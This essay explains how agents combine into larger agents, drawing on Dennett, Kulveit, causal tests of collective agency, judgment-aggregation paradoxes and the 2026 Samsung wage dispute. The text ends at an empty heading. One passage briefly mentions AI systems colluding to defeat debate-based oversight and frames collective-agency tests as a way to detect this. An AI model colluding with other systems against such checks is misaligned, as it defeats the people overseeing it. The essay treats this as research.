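# The Future Scale of Agency: How Agents Combine into Larger Agents, and What AI May Change

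## What it means for agency to sit at a level

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can usefully predict by ascribing goals and beliefs to it. People are the standard case, but the word also covers animals, some machines and some organisations. Many agents consist of smaller ones, as animals consist of cells, and firms and states consist of people. Philosophers, biologists, economists and AI researchers have studied how smaller agents combine, what holds the combination together and how large it can grow. These questions have practical importance because AI systems can work inside existing firms and states, form groups of their own, or take over tasks that used to need many people. In future, control may lie with ever-larger agents, with agents at many levels at once, or with smaller units than today.

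A pay dispute at Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, showed agency at several levels on a single day, Wednesday 20 May 2026. According to LatestLY's *Samsung's Union Puts off Strike After Reaching Wage Deal with Company* (2026), an Associated Press story, the main union had called an 18-day strike to begin the next morning. It wanted 15 percent of annual operating profit for bonuses and an end to the cap that limited bonuses to half of a worker's salary. Management thought this excessive for a business whose profits swing so widely. The government wanted the plants to keep running. The prime minister had said a strike could cause 100 trillion won (about $66 billion) in damage, and officials had threatened to force a settlement under emergency powers.

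People inside the firm also wanted different things. Staff in the smartphone, television and appliance businesses had their own union, which left the negotiating team before that evening's tentative deal. Six days later it asked a court to block the vote on the deal, which mainly rewarded the chip divisions, as The Straits Times' *Samsung consumer electronics union asks court to block vote on pay deal* (2026) reported. Some memory-chip workers stood to collect about $416,000 each in bonuses for the year.

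The sentence "the worker wanted the money" is uncontroversial. "Samsung wanted to limit its commitments" and "South Korea wanted the chips" have the same grammar, but deciding when such sentences are worth using requires a test.

### Three stances and a working test

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

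From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do by applying the laws of nature to its physical state. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online explainer, gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, whose motion we can predict precisely if we know about gravity and friction. This would work in principle for the chess computer, but nobody could carry out the calculation. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks or loses power, since an unplugged machine will not respond however good its program is.

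From the design stance, the predictor ignores what the machine is made of and relies on what each part is for. Someone with a copy of the program can predict the move by following its instructions, provided nothing malfunctions. Dennett observed that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

That leaves the intentional stance. The predictor assumes that the machine has a goal (checkmate), some information (the rules and the position of the pieces) and enough competence to pick a good move given both, then works out what that move would be. This is still the human opponent's best way to predict the machine's moves, although the prediction goes wrong where the program has a weakness, and the opponent may be unable to make any prediction if several moves look equally good.

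Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system helps someone explain and predict what it does. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on the predictor's purposes, and people can correctly take different stances toward the same machine. Its opponent treats it as a player, its programmer as a design, and its repairer as a physical object. Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful where there is reason to think a system is well designed for its goals and where the other two stances are impractical. Natural selection provides such a reason for animals, and competition and deliberate organisation may provide one for firms, though less dependably.

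Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, turned this into a test for collectives. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he calls something an agent if its description from the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" compresses a very long physical description into six words. The working test for a group is then whether ascribing goals to the whole predicts its behavior better than describing its parts does.

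Samsung passes fairly well. Suppose an outsider ascribes to the firm the goal of avoiding fixed pay commitments in a cyclical business, and the belief that a long strike would cost more than a generous settlement. The outsider would then expect Samsung to hold out until late, ask a court to restrict the strike, and settle on bonuses that depend on profits. Samsung did all three. International Business Times' *Samsung Electronics Union Delays Strike After Tentative Deal* (2026) reports that, under the tentative terms, the chip unit's special bonuses are due only if annual operating profit reaches 200 trillion won up to 2028, and 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035. Predicting after the event is easy, and a fair test would need forecasts made beforehand. Still, the ascription fits in one sentence and requires no facts about any particular employee.

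A random crowd is not an agent at the level of the crowd. Shoppers in a mall have goals, and the movement of the crowd follows from those goals and the width of the corridors, so ascribing a further goal to the crowd adds nothing. This stays true if a fire alarm sends everyone towards the exits, because we can already predict that the crowd will move together from the fact that each person wants to get out.

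A common employer is not enough to make workers a single agent either. Anyone who treated "the Samsung workforce" as one agent would have struggled to explain why one union went to court against another union's pay deal. The rift lasted, and by August the union on the consumer side was demanding extra compensation worth 1,000 Samsung shares per employee (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*). An observer can explain this dispute better by ascribing goals to the divisions than to the workforce as a whole.

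Some philosophers hold that all talk of what a group wants is a figure of speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* replies that the explanatory power of such talk is at least prima facie evidence that it is not simply false, though it grants that false theories sometimes explain a good deal. Tollefsen's *Interpreting Organizations* argues that organisations are genuine intentional agents because they have a rational point of view, from which they deliberate and which carries authority and responsibility. The working test requires much less, since a firm can pass it without being conscious or deserving blame. This weaker claim is enough for asking where control will sit in future. However, the test leaves unclear what makes one description "better" than another, since a description may be shorter but less accurate. Researchers have proposed formal tests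 that rely less on the observer's judgement.

### Hierarchical agency

Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), written as a conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, gave the layered arrangement its name. A *superagent* is an agent composed of other agents, which are its *subagents*. *Hierarchical agency* exists when there are at least two layers, a whole and its parts, and it is useful to describe both as agents.

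Dennett's chess computer is an agent, but it fails the condition because it has no subagents, since its parts are adders and switches. The shoppers in the mall also fail it, because they are agents without a superagent. A corporation meets the condition with its departments and staff, as does a state with its citizens, and Kulveit counts multicellular organisms as well. He admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from agents that merely happen to be together, so he falls back on the working test.

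Some cases are still disputed. Kulveit describes his own mind as a set of parts with different desires, among them reducing the risks from advanced AI and drinking good tea. Critics agree that one can model a mind this way but reply that the model is not very useful. This objection accepts the test, so answering it would take better predictions from the model rather than more description of the inner parts.

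Levels describe which agents contain which, and the distribution of control among them has to be established separately. The words "super" and "upper" can wrongly suggest that the containing agent is more powerful. In a reply to a reader of the post, Kulveit points out that the direction from part to whole is independent of relative strength. His example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, a superagent whose members are subagents. Any one of those members has far more capacity to act in the world than the society does.

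That distribution also changes. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit contrasts a cult, whose members lose agency to the group, with a well-functioning family, which acts as a unit and leaves its members more capable than they would be alone. Agency can also shift down to the members until the superagent weakens or falls apart. Samsung's main union weakened in this way within weeks of its deal, reportedly losing its status as a majority union after a sharp fall in membership (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). Kulveit complains that game theory describes relations between agents on the same level well, but nothing comparable describes relations between a whole and its parts. He wants a mathematical theory in which a whole and its parts are the same kind of object.

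### What "larger" can mean

Discussions of larger agents conflate at least three quantities. The first is the number of parts, such as people, cells or machines, that compose the agent. The second is how far its goals extend in space and time. The third is its control, meaning the share of outcomes in some domain that depend on what it does.

Samsung shows how much these measures can differ. It has a little over 120,000 employees in a country of more than 50 million people, so by number of parts it is about a quarter of one percent of South Korea. Yet it accounts for 22.8 percent of the country's exports and 26 percent of its stock market, according to the prime minister's figures in Mediafax's *Coreea de Sud încearcă să evite o grevă la Samsung* (2026).

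The same gap exists inside the firm. Engadget's *Samsung faces strike from nearly 48,000 union workers* (2026) reports that the planned strikers made up 38 percent of Samsung's workforce in South Korea and came mostly from the memory division. The division that includes the memory business had just earned 53.7 trillion of the company's 57.2 trillion won in quarterly operating profit, or about 94 percent. A minority of the staff could therefore disrupt the source of nearly all the profit, which largely explains why a pay dispute reached the prime minister.

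The quantities can also move in opposite directions over time. When Samsung's main union settled in May, it went from planning an 18-day strike to negotiating terms that run until 2035, so its aims extended much further into the future. Its membership then shrank, which weakened its claim to speak for the workforce. A single person who wants humanity to last a million years is a more extreme case, since that person has only one body and hardly any control over the result.

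AI is likely to further weaken the link between how many people an organization employs and how much it controls. In the Filan interview, Kulveit describes a corporation that gradually moves its thinking from employees to AI systems and remains an agent throughout, while the individuals in it lose power. Such a firm could employ fewer people every year and control more. Whether it also has fewer parts depends on whether each running copy of an AI system counts as a part. The definition of a superagent allows copies to count, provided they pass the test themselves.

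### Patterns the future could follow

Forecasts about the scale of agency fall roughly into five patterns. The names below are only labels for sorting them.

In an *upward shift*, control moves from smaller agents to the ever-larger agents that contain them. A big new organisation does not qualify if its members remain as capable as before. Kulveit's cult is a small-scale example, and in the most extreme case one agent acts for the whole world. The loss can be hard to detect by asking members, because people in a cult tend to approve of what they are doing.

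*Nesting* also adds larger agents, but the smaller ones keep their agency and may gain some. The family is the friendly example. A larger example would be an international body that settles disputes between states while the states still make most decisions about their own affairs. Nested agents can also be in conflict. The parties at Samsung fought for months, and each remained an agent whose goals the others had to take into account.

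*Dispersal* is the opposite, with smaller units gaining control relative to larger ones. Examples include a federation whose provinces take back their powers and a union whose members leave and bargain for themselves. Conflict alone is not evidence of dispersal, since a rebellious part may lose and gain no control.

Other agents overlap, or do not last long enough to form a level. A memory-chip engineer in Suwon may belong to Samsung, to a union and to the South Korean state, and may own shares as well. The union is not a department of the firm and does not contain it. Another Samsung union, with some 20,000 members, represents workers in both the chip and non-chip divisions, according to The Straits Times. The joint negotiating team was an agent of sorts for a few months, until one of its member unions walked out. A diagram that places each agent inside exactly one larger agent cannot represent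 these cases. If most future agents resemble the negotiating team, the question of which level is winning will not have a clear answer.

The remaining pattern involves no larger agent. Some processes steer outcomes on a huge scale, but ascribing goals to them is of little use. Demand for AI hardware raised Samsung's first-quarter operating profit eightfold, which led to a quarrel between the firm and its workers over the windfall, though no one had set out to cause one. An economist would explain the rise in profit by supply, demand and the incentives of buyers and sellers. Adding that "the market wanted memory workers to be rich" would not improve any forecast. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because some theorists model a single reasoner as a market of simple traders betting against one another, and in their model a market makes up the inside of an agent. As with the crowd, one has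 to try ascribing goals to the process and see whether that helps predict anything.

The pattern an observer reports will often depend on what the observer means by "larger." Suppose a firm of fifty people running many AI systems drives a firm of 100,000 people out of business and takes over its customers and those of its rivals. An observer who measures size by number of people sees control pass to a smaller agent, which looks like dispersal, while one who measures it by share of outcomes sees a larger agent replace several smaller ones, which is an upward shift if the fifty people no longer decide much themselves.

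## How to tell whether a group acts as one agent

The working test is whether ascribing goals to a whole helps to predict it, but an observer who looks only at past behaviour can mistake a coincidence for a purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

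This lets an experimenter test for agency by changing the circumstances and seeing whether behaviour changes as the supposed goal requires. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the idea from single agents to groups.

### Two models and a mapping

Their test starts with a detailed causal model of the group and all its members. Some variables record what happens, such as an action, a state of the world or a payoff. Each is paired with a mechanism variable, which records the rule that produces it. The mechanism for a member's action is the member's policy, which specifies what the member would do given each thing it might observe. Policies can depend on other mechanisms. For example, a driver who learns that the roads are icy may start to brake earlier.

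A member counts as an agent relative to a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Its policy must maximise expected utility, given everyone else's policies and the way the world works. Game theorists call such a policy a best response. The member's policy must remain a best response however the other policies or the world change. The framework also allows other standards of rationality.

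The next step is a simpler model with fewer agents, for instance one decision-maker in place of a thousand. A mapping between the detailed model and the simpler one specifies which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, how their values translate (600 separate votes in favour become "the motion passed"), and how interventions translate (a tax on each citizen becomes a change in what the country prefers).

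The two models then have to agree. An experimenter can intervene on the detailed model, let the members settle into an equilibrium and translate the result upwards. Or the experimenter can translate the intervention first, apply it to the simple model and let that settle. Both routes must give the same probabilities:

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

Here V stands for the detailed variables, V* for the simple ones and y for the intervention, while τ translates values and ω interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention that the mapping covers, and also when there is no intervention. If it does, and one agent in the simple model stands for several in the detailed model, those several agents form a collective agent. A *strong* abstraction also requires every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms to correspond to some intervention on the detailed model.

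### A pair that pursues what neither part pursues

Engineers often train a program as two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and training makes its predictions more accurate. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. That action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. Neither part maximises reward. The critic scores as well for correctly predicting a low reward as a high one, and the actor follows the ratings even when they are wrong.

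Suppose a critic accurately rates two actions by their expected reward, and an actor takes the action with the higher rating. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.9; otherwise, each leads to state 0. A reward arrives with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.6 in state 1. The critic therefore rates action 0 at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20 and action 1 at 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55, so the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the ratings become 0.50 and 0.15, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent maximising reward would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for all values of the probabilities, so the model with one reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the model with an actor and a critic.

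The proof resolves a puzzle in AI safety, where researchers use causal diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. One reasonable-looking diagram, in which only the critic is an agent, implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which is plainly wrong. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a coarser diagram with a single agent gives the right answer, but they did not explain what made that diagram legitimate. The mapping now shows why it is.

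However, the mapping covers changes to the action, the state and the reward, but not to the critic. If an engineer made the critic give false ratings, the actor would follow them, and the one-agent model can't represent this. Someone who changes the pair's environment can therefore treat it as one agent, but someone who repairs its parts has to treat it as two.

A shared goal is not enough to make two agents into one. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 otherwise. They can get stuck at both choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both. The detailed model therefore has two possible outcomes where the simple model has one, and the pair fails the test. The pair passes if each player chooses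 on the assumption that the other will adapt to the choice, because both then pick 1. Whether systems with the same goal act as one agent depends on how they reason about each other. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues does not account for this. It assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot with a shared goal to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as a mistake.

### Ruling agency out

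Anything can pass a careless version of the test. If we say a rock has a utility of five whatever happens, then anything it does maximises its utility. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have long known that a reward of zero everywhere is likewise consistent with any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a description avoids false predictions by making no real predictions.

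They therefore call something a *non-trivial* agent only if it responds differently to the same observations in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition. The condition is still weak, because anything whose responses vary in this way can pass if it is assigned a constant utility function. Whoever applies the test also has to choose a utility function that rules out some behaviour.

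This definition makes it possible to prove that certain groups are not agents. Jørgensen and colleagues' proposition assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction and that every member of the supposed collective agent has a fixed policy, which stays the same however the other mechanisms change. It also assumes that the mapping never merges two different observations into one. Because the abstraction is strong, any two settings of the simple model's other mechanisms can each be produced by some detailed intervention. The members' policies are fixed, so they respond to the same observations in the same way under both interventions. The mapping keeps different observations distinct, so the group as a whole also responds in the same way under both. A non-trivial agent would respond differently for some pair of settings, so the group is not one.

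The assumption about merging is easy to overlook. For example, a clerk might approve every loan under $10,000 and refuse the rest. If a summary records only "an application arrived", the approval rate will rise whenever applicants start asking for smaller loans, and the clerk will seem to have changed policy.

Such a result could help with safety schemes like debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and the scheme fails if they collude. But it covers only members with fixed policies, and whether a policy is fixed depends on how much of the system one includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat will not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, though designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. By their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Similarly,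 a committee that applies a rulebook mechanically may not count as an agent unless one includes the people who can rewrite the rulebook.

### Five countries voting on pollution

Few real groups will match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility

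aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The first two terms give a benefit from polluting that levels off and then declines, and the third gives the harm from everyone's pollution. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. The interventions reduce a for individual citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might.

In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In the simple model, the five countries are the players, each with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to predict how changes in citizens' preferences change a country's preferences. They then tested it on 500 new interventions against a baseline that predicted no change. The table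 gives the average absolute error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Countries as agents | Baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their full preferences, and monetary transfers make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The country then picks the level of pollution that gives its citizens the highest total utility. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so each country is an agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from learning the mapping. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule unrealistic and use it as a simple baseline.

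Median voting is more informative. The country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. A tax can change which citizen is in the middle, so no formula guarantees that the country will choose as a single agent would. The countries still came close to behaving as agents.

The random dictator rule picks one citizen from each country by lot and follows that citizen's preferences. Each dictator is an agent, but the next one drawn may want something else, so the country has no stable goal that could be used to predict its choices. Part of the error comes from the randomness of the draw, since even complete knowledge of the citizens would not reveal who will be picked. This randomness also makes the baseline do badly under this rule.

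The citizens were the same under all three rules, so the procedure that combined their preferences made a country more or less like a single agent. The size of the improvement deserves less weight, because a baseline that ignores the intervention is easy to beat. An equally flexible model without agents might have predicted pollution just as well. The agent description is at least short, with two ratios per country instead of three numbers per citizen, although finding those ratios took a neural network.

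### A group without intent, made of members with intent

A toy model by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy shows, in a case small enough to check by hand, how a group of agents can fail to form a single agent. In her model, a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it the single best decision. Constant utilities can't meet this condition because they make all decisions equally good. Kosoy applies the same test to a group by treating the members' decisions as one combined decision and everyone else as part of the world.

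Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Their choices make sense in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two faces match and the other wins if they differ. Each player may believe that the opponent can predict a choice of heads or tails but not the result of a toss. A player who believes this expects to lose with heads or tails and to win half the time by tossing. Tossing is then the single best decision, so each player has intent.

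The pair does not, because no utility function makes tossing its single best decision. Two tosses make all four combinations of faces equally likely, so the value of tossing to the pair is the average of the four combinations' values. An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it, so the pair would do at least as well by choosing its favourite combination outright.

If both players choose heads, the pair does have intent, since it might value two heads above everything else. This is a weak test, because two strangers who both happened to choose heads would also pass. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic. To tell a purpose from a coincidence, we would have to change the players' circumstances and watch what they do, as in the causal test.

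### Does agency depend on who is looking?

For all these tests, the observer must first choose which variables to include, which utilities to allow and which interventions to try. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior commitment, and they call a full set of commitments a reference frame.

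The boundary around a person wielding a stick can include the stick or leave it out. Kenton and colleagues say that, in their method, whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the model contains. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, unless some further principle excludes goals like that. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule does.

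In the pollution model, whether the five countries together count as one world-sized agent depends on which goal an observer attributes to them. They don't act like an agent that maximises the sum of their utilities, which would pollute less because it would count the harm each country does to the others. But the model's equations imply that a different utility function reproduces their choices exactly. This function divides each country's private benefit from polluting by that country's sensitivity to global damage, adds the five results, and subtracts the square of world pollution once. Nobody in the model has this goal, and stating it takes as many numbers as describing the countries separately.

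So agency depends on the frame, but some answers are still better than others, just as a speedometer can be wrong even though speed depends on a frame of reference. Once an observer has fixed the variables, the mapping and the interventions, whether the two models agree no longer depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues suggest, following Dennett, that predictive or explanatory power could be used to choose between frames. By that standard, describing the world as one agent in the pollution model is no better than describing the five countries separately. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

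Some dependence on the frame also comes from flaws in particular methods. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues show that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in a model with explicit mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them. They instead use ordinary causal models and measure how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour, which makes goal-directedness a matter of degree.

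Anyone who claims that agents are getting larger therefore has to use the same frame over time. If an analyst counts a firm's suppliers as outsiders in one decade and as parts of the firm in the next, the firm will seem to have grown even if only the analyst's boundary has changed.

### Does a group agent need shared intentions?

Many philosophers look for the unity of a group in the minds of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers might make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and since the movements are the same, Searle concluded that the difference lies in the participants' intentions.

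Michael Bratman analyses shared intentions in terms of ordinary individual ones. Each person intends that the group do the thing together and that everyone's detailed plans fit. Two people who mean to paint a house together do not yet share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Each person must also be disposed to adjust if the plans stop fitting, so plans that fit only by luck are not enough.

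Raimo Tuomela required more of members acting in what he called the we-mode. As Preyer and Peter summarise it, they take part for a unified group reason, are "necessarily" in the same position, and have a collective commitment that rests on their joint intentions. Requiring a group reason may be too strict, since legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

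A defender of the behavioural approach can answer Searle by asking how each group would behave in different circumstances. If the rain stopped, the picnickers would stop running but the dancers would carry on. If one dancer fell, the others might change the routine to cover for her. The causal test compares groups across changes like these, so it can distinguish the two groups even though they once moved identically.

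Large group agents also seem not to need intentions that all their members share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose physics research the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and has no interest in beating the Soviet Union, but the country may still have that goal, and the student's work still serves it. Conversely, two friends painting a house may share an intention even though an observer could predict their behavior perfectly well by treating them as two individuals. Whether people are acting together is a different question from whether the group is usefully described as an agent, and much of the dispute comes from treating the two questions as one.

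Accounts built on plans also have difficulty with agents that do not plan. Asarnow notes in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* that small children and some animals can interact socially in sophisticated ways although they lack plan-like intentions, and that existing theories largely leave open whether such agents can act together.

Bratman's later work brings the two sides closer. According to *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023), his 2022 book treats institutions as genuine agents that consist of social rules of procedure shared by many of their members. Members then need to agree on how the institution decides, but they don't all have to want what it decides to do. This fits the voting simulation, where the result depended on the procedure. *Bratman on institutional agency* objects that his theory gives no plausible account of what an institution believes, what evidence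 it has or its reasons for acting, all of which matter when people judge its conduct.

The behavioural approach faces a similar objection because the causal test, like the working test, cannot show that a group has a point of view or deserves blame. Some philosophers also argue that if the members' attitudes fully explain what a group does, there is no reason to ascribe a mind to the group too. That argument does not count against the causal test, which requires both the detailed model and the simple one to be correct.

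An observer who only wants to predict a group's behavior still has reason to ask what its members intend. People who intend to make their plans fit together will probably renegotiate when the plans clash, even in situations nobody has tested. Members whose interests merely happen to match may stop acting together when those interests change. Nobody can run a thousand trial interventions on a real country, so observers often have to rely on evidence about its members' intentions and its rules for combining them.

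## How many judgments become one body's judgment

Rules for combining members' views can lead a group to a conclusion that most of its members reject. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges. In their standard example, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) suppose that three judges vote as follows.

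| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict each other. A majority thinks there was a contract and a majority thinks the defendant breached it, but a majority also thinks the defendant is not liable. This can happen because judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the contract while judges 2 and 3 form the majority on the breach, so only judge 3 belongs to both.

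If the court votes only on liability, the defendant wins. If it votes separately on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and then applies the law, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think the defendant should win. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that reasons together about connected questions.

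A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. If they vote on each condition separately, all three conditions pass two to one, and the group concludes that it should buy the guard, although every worker opposes buying it.

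The connected questions may also come up months apart. A political party might vote in January to promise tax cuts and in June to promise more defence spending. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently say, and a majority of its members may dislike the positions that remain.

### Why no simple rule avoids the dilemma

Replacing majority voting with another simple rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit considered any group of two or more members who judge at least two basic propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They placed three conditions on the procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

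- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: all members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view of a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

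They also required the group's judgments to be as rational as those of its members:

- *Completeness*: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation.
- *Consistency*: the group never accepts both.
- *Deductive closure*: the group accepts every proposition under discussion that follows from others it accepts.

They proved that no procedure satisfies all six conditions.

The three judges show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it, so two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same treatment. In the court, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there was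 both a contract and a breach, which implies that there was a contract, a proposition it did not accept.

The same argument covers larger odd-numbered groups if we add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so all three still have equal support. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both or neither, so its judgments are either inconsistent or incomplete.

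Rules that require two-thirds or unanimity also satisfy universal domain, anonymity and systematicity, so they must fail one of the rationality conditions. The theorem shows that some combination of views will cause such a failure, but not how often this will happen. Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A court, for example, has an obvious reason to treat liability differently from the findings it depends on.

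The theorem resembles an older one about combining preferences, by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a coherent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options using only members' rankings of those two, and giving no single person the power to dictate the result. For example, if three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If we treat "A is better than B" as a proposition, this is another set of inconsistent majority judgments. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Group Agency* points out that a generalisation of the List–Pettit theorem entails Arrow's. With only two options this problem does not arise, and majority voting is the only procedure that meets a similar set of conditions. List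 and Pettit's *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* starts from this result, which dates from 1952.

### What each way out costs

Real courts and committees often do reach consistent decisions. If their procedures guarantee this whatever the members think, those procedures must violate at least one of the conditions. The table shows how four procedures combine the same three judges' judgments.

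| Procedure | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Majorities overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises, then deduce | yes | yes | yes | Judges 1 and 2 on liability |
| Fixed order: contract, liability, breach | yes | no | no | Judges 2 and 3 on breach |
| Judge 2 decides on contract, judge 1 on breach | no | no | no | Judges 1 and 3 on contract, judges 2 and 3 on breach |
| Require more than two-thirds | no finding | no finding | no finding | None, but the court decides nothing |

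Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because the votes on liability no longer count. If the worker-owners used it, they would impose on themselves a pay cut that none of them wants. Members must also agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit note that they often will not. One member judges the separate issues first and infers the overall answer, while another is surer of the overall answer and uses it to correct a judgment on one of the issues.

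Under a fixed order of priority, the group takes one proposition at a time and votes on it unless earlier decisions already settle the answer. In the court, the earlier decisions always override the majority's view on the last question. If the judges take liability first and breach next, they must then find that there was no contract. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose among three different sets of findings without changing anyone's vote. The political party decides its questions in the order they come up.

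Delegation gives up anonymity by assigning each premise to a specialist. If judges 1 and 2 swap the questions they have in the table, the court finds a contract, a breach and liability. Three of the six ways to assign the two questions to different judges make the defendant liable. The loss of responsiveness may be worth accepting if the specialists know more than their colleagues. In the extreme case one person decides everything, and the group is consistent because that person is. List and Pettit see a milder form of this in companies, where directors keep the firm's decisions coherent but shareholders can revolt.

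A supermajority rule gives up completeness. For *k* propositions, counting each together with its negation as one, the required share is more than (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is two-thirds for the court's three questions. If more than two-thirds of members accept each of three propositions, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. That member's judgments are consistent, so the propositions the group accepts are consistent. However, more than two-thirds of three judges means all three, and they are not unanimous on any question, so the court would reach no judgment. With ten questions, a group would need more than 90 percent agreement on each.

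Even when a supermajority accepts each premise, the group may have to draw a conclusion that no supermajority supports. Suppose seven of ten judges find a contract and seven find a breach, but only four find both. Under a supermajority rule, the court accepts both premises but has no view on liability. If it deduces liability from the premises, it rules against the defendant with the support of only four judges.

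A group can also avoid the dilemma if its members' views are alike in a particular way. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting gives consistent judgments when members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the number of members is odd, the group then adopts exactly the views of the person in the middle. The three judges cannot form such a line. Each disagrees with both others on one question and would therefore have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. If discussion persuaded judge 2 that there was a contract, the inconsistency would disappear, but no procedure can guarantee that judge 2 will be persuaded.

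### A mind that cannot be read off its members' minds

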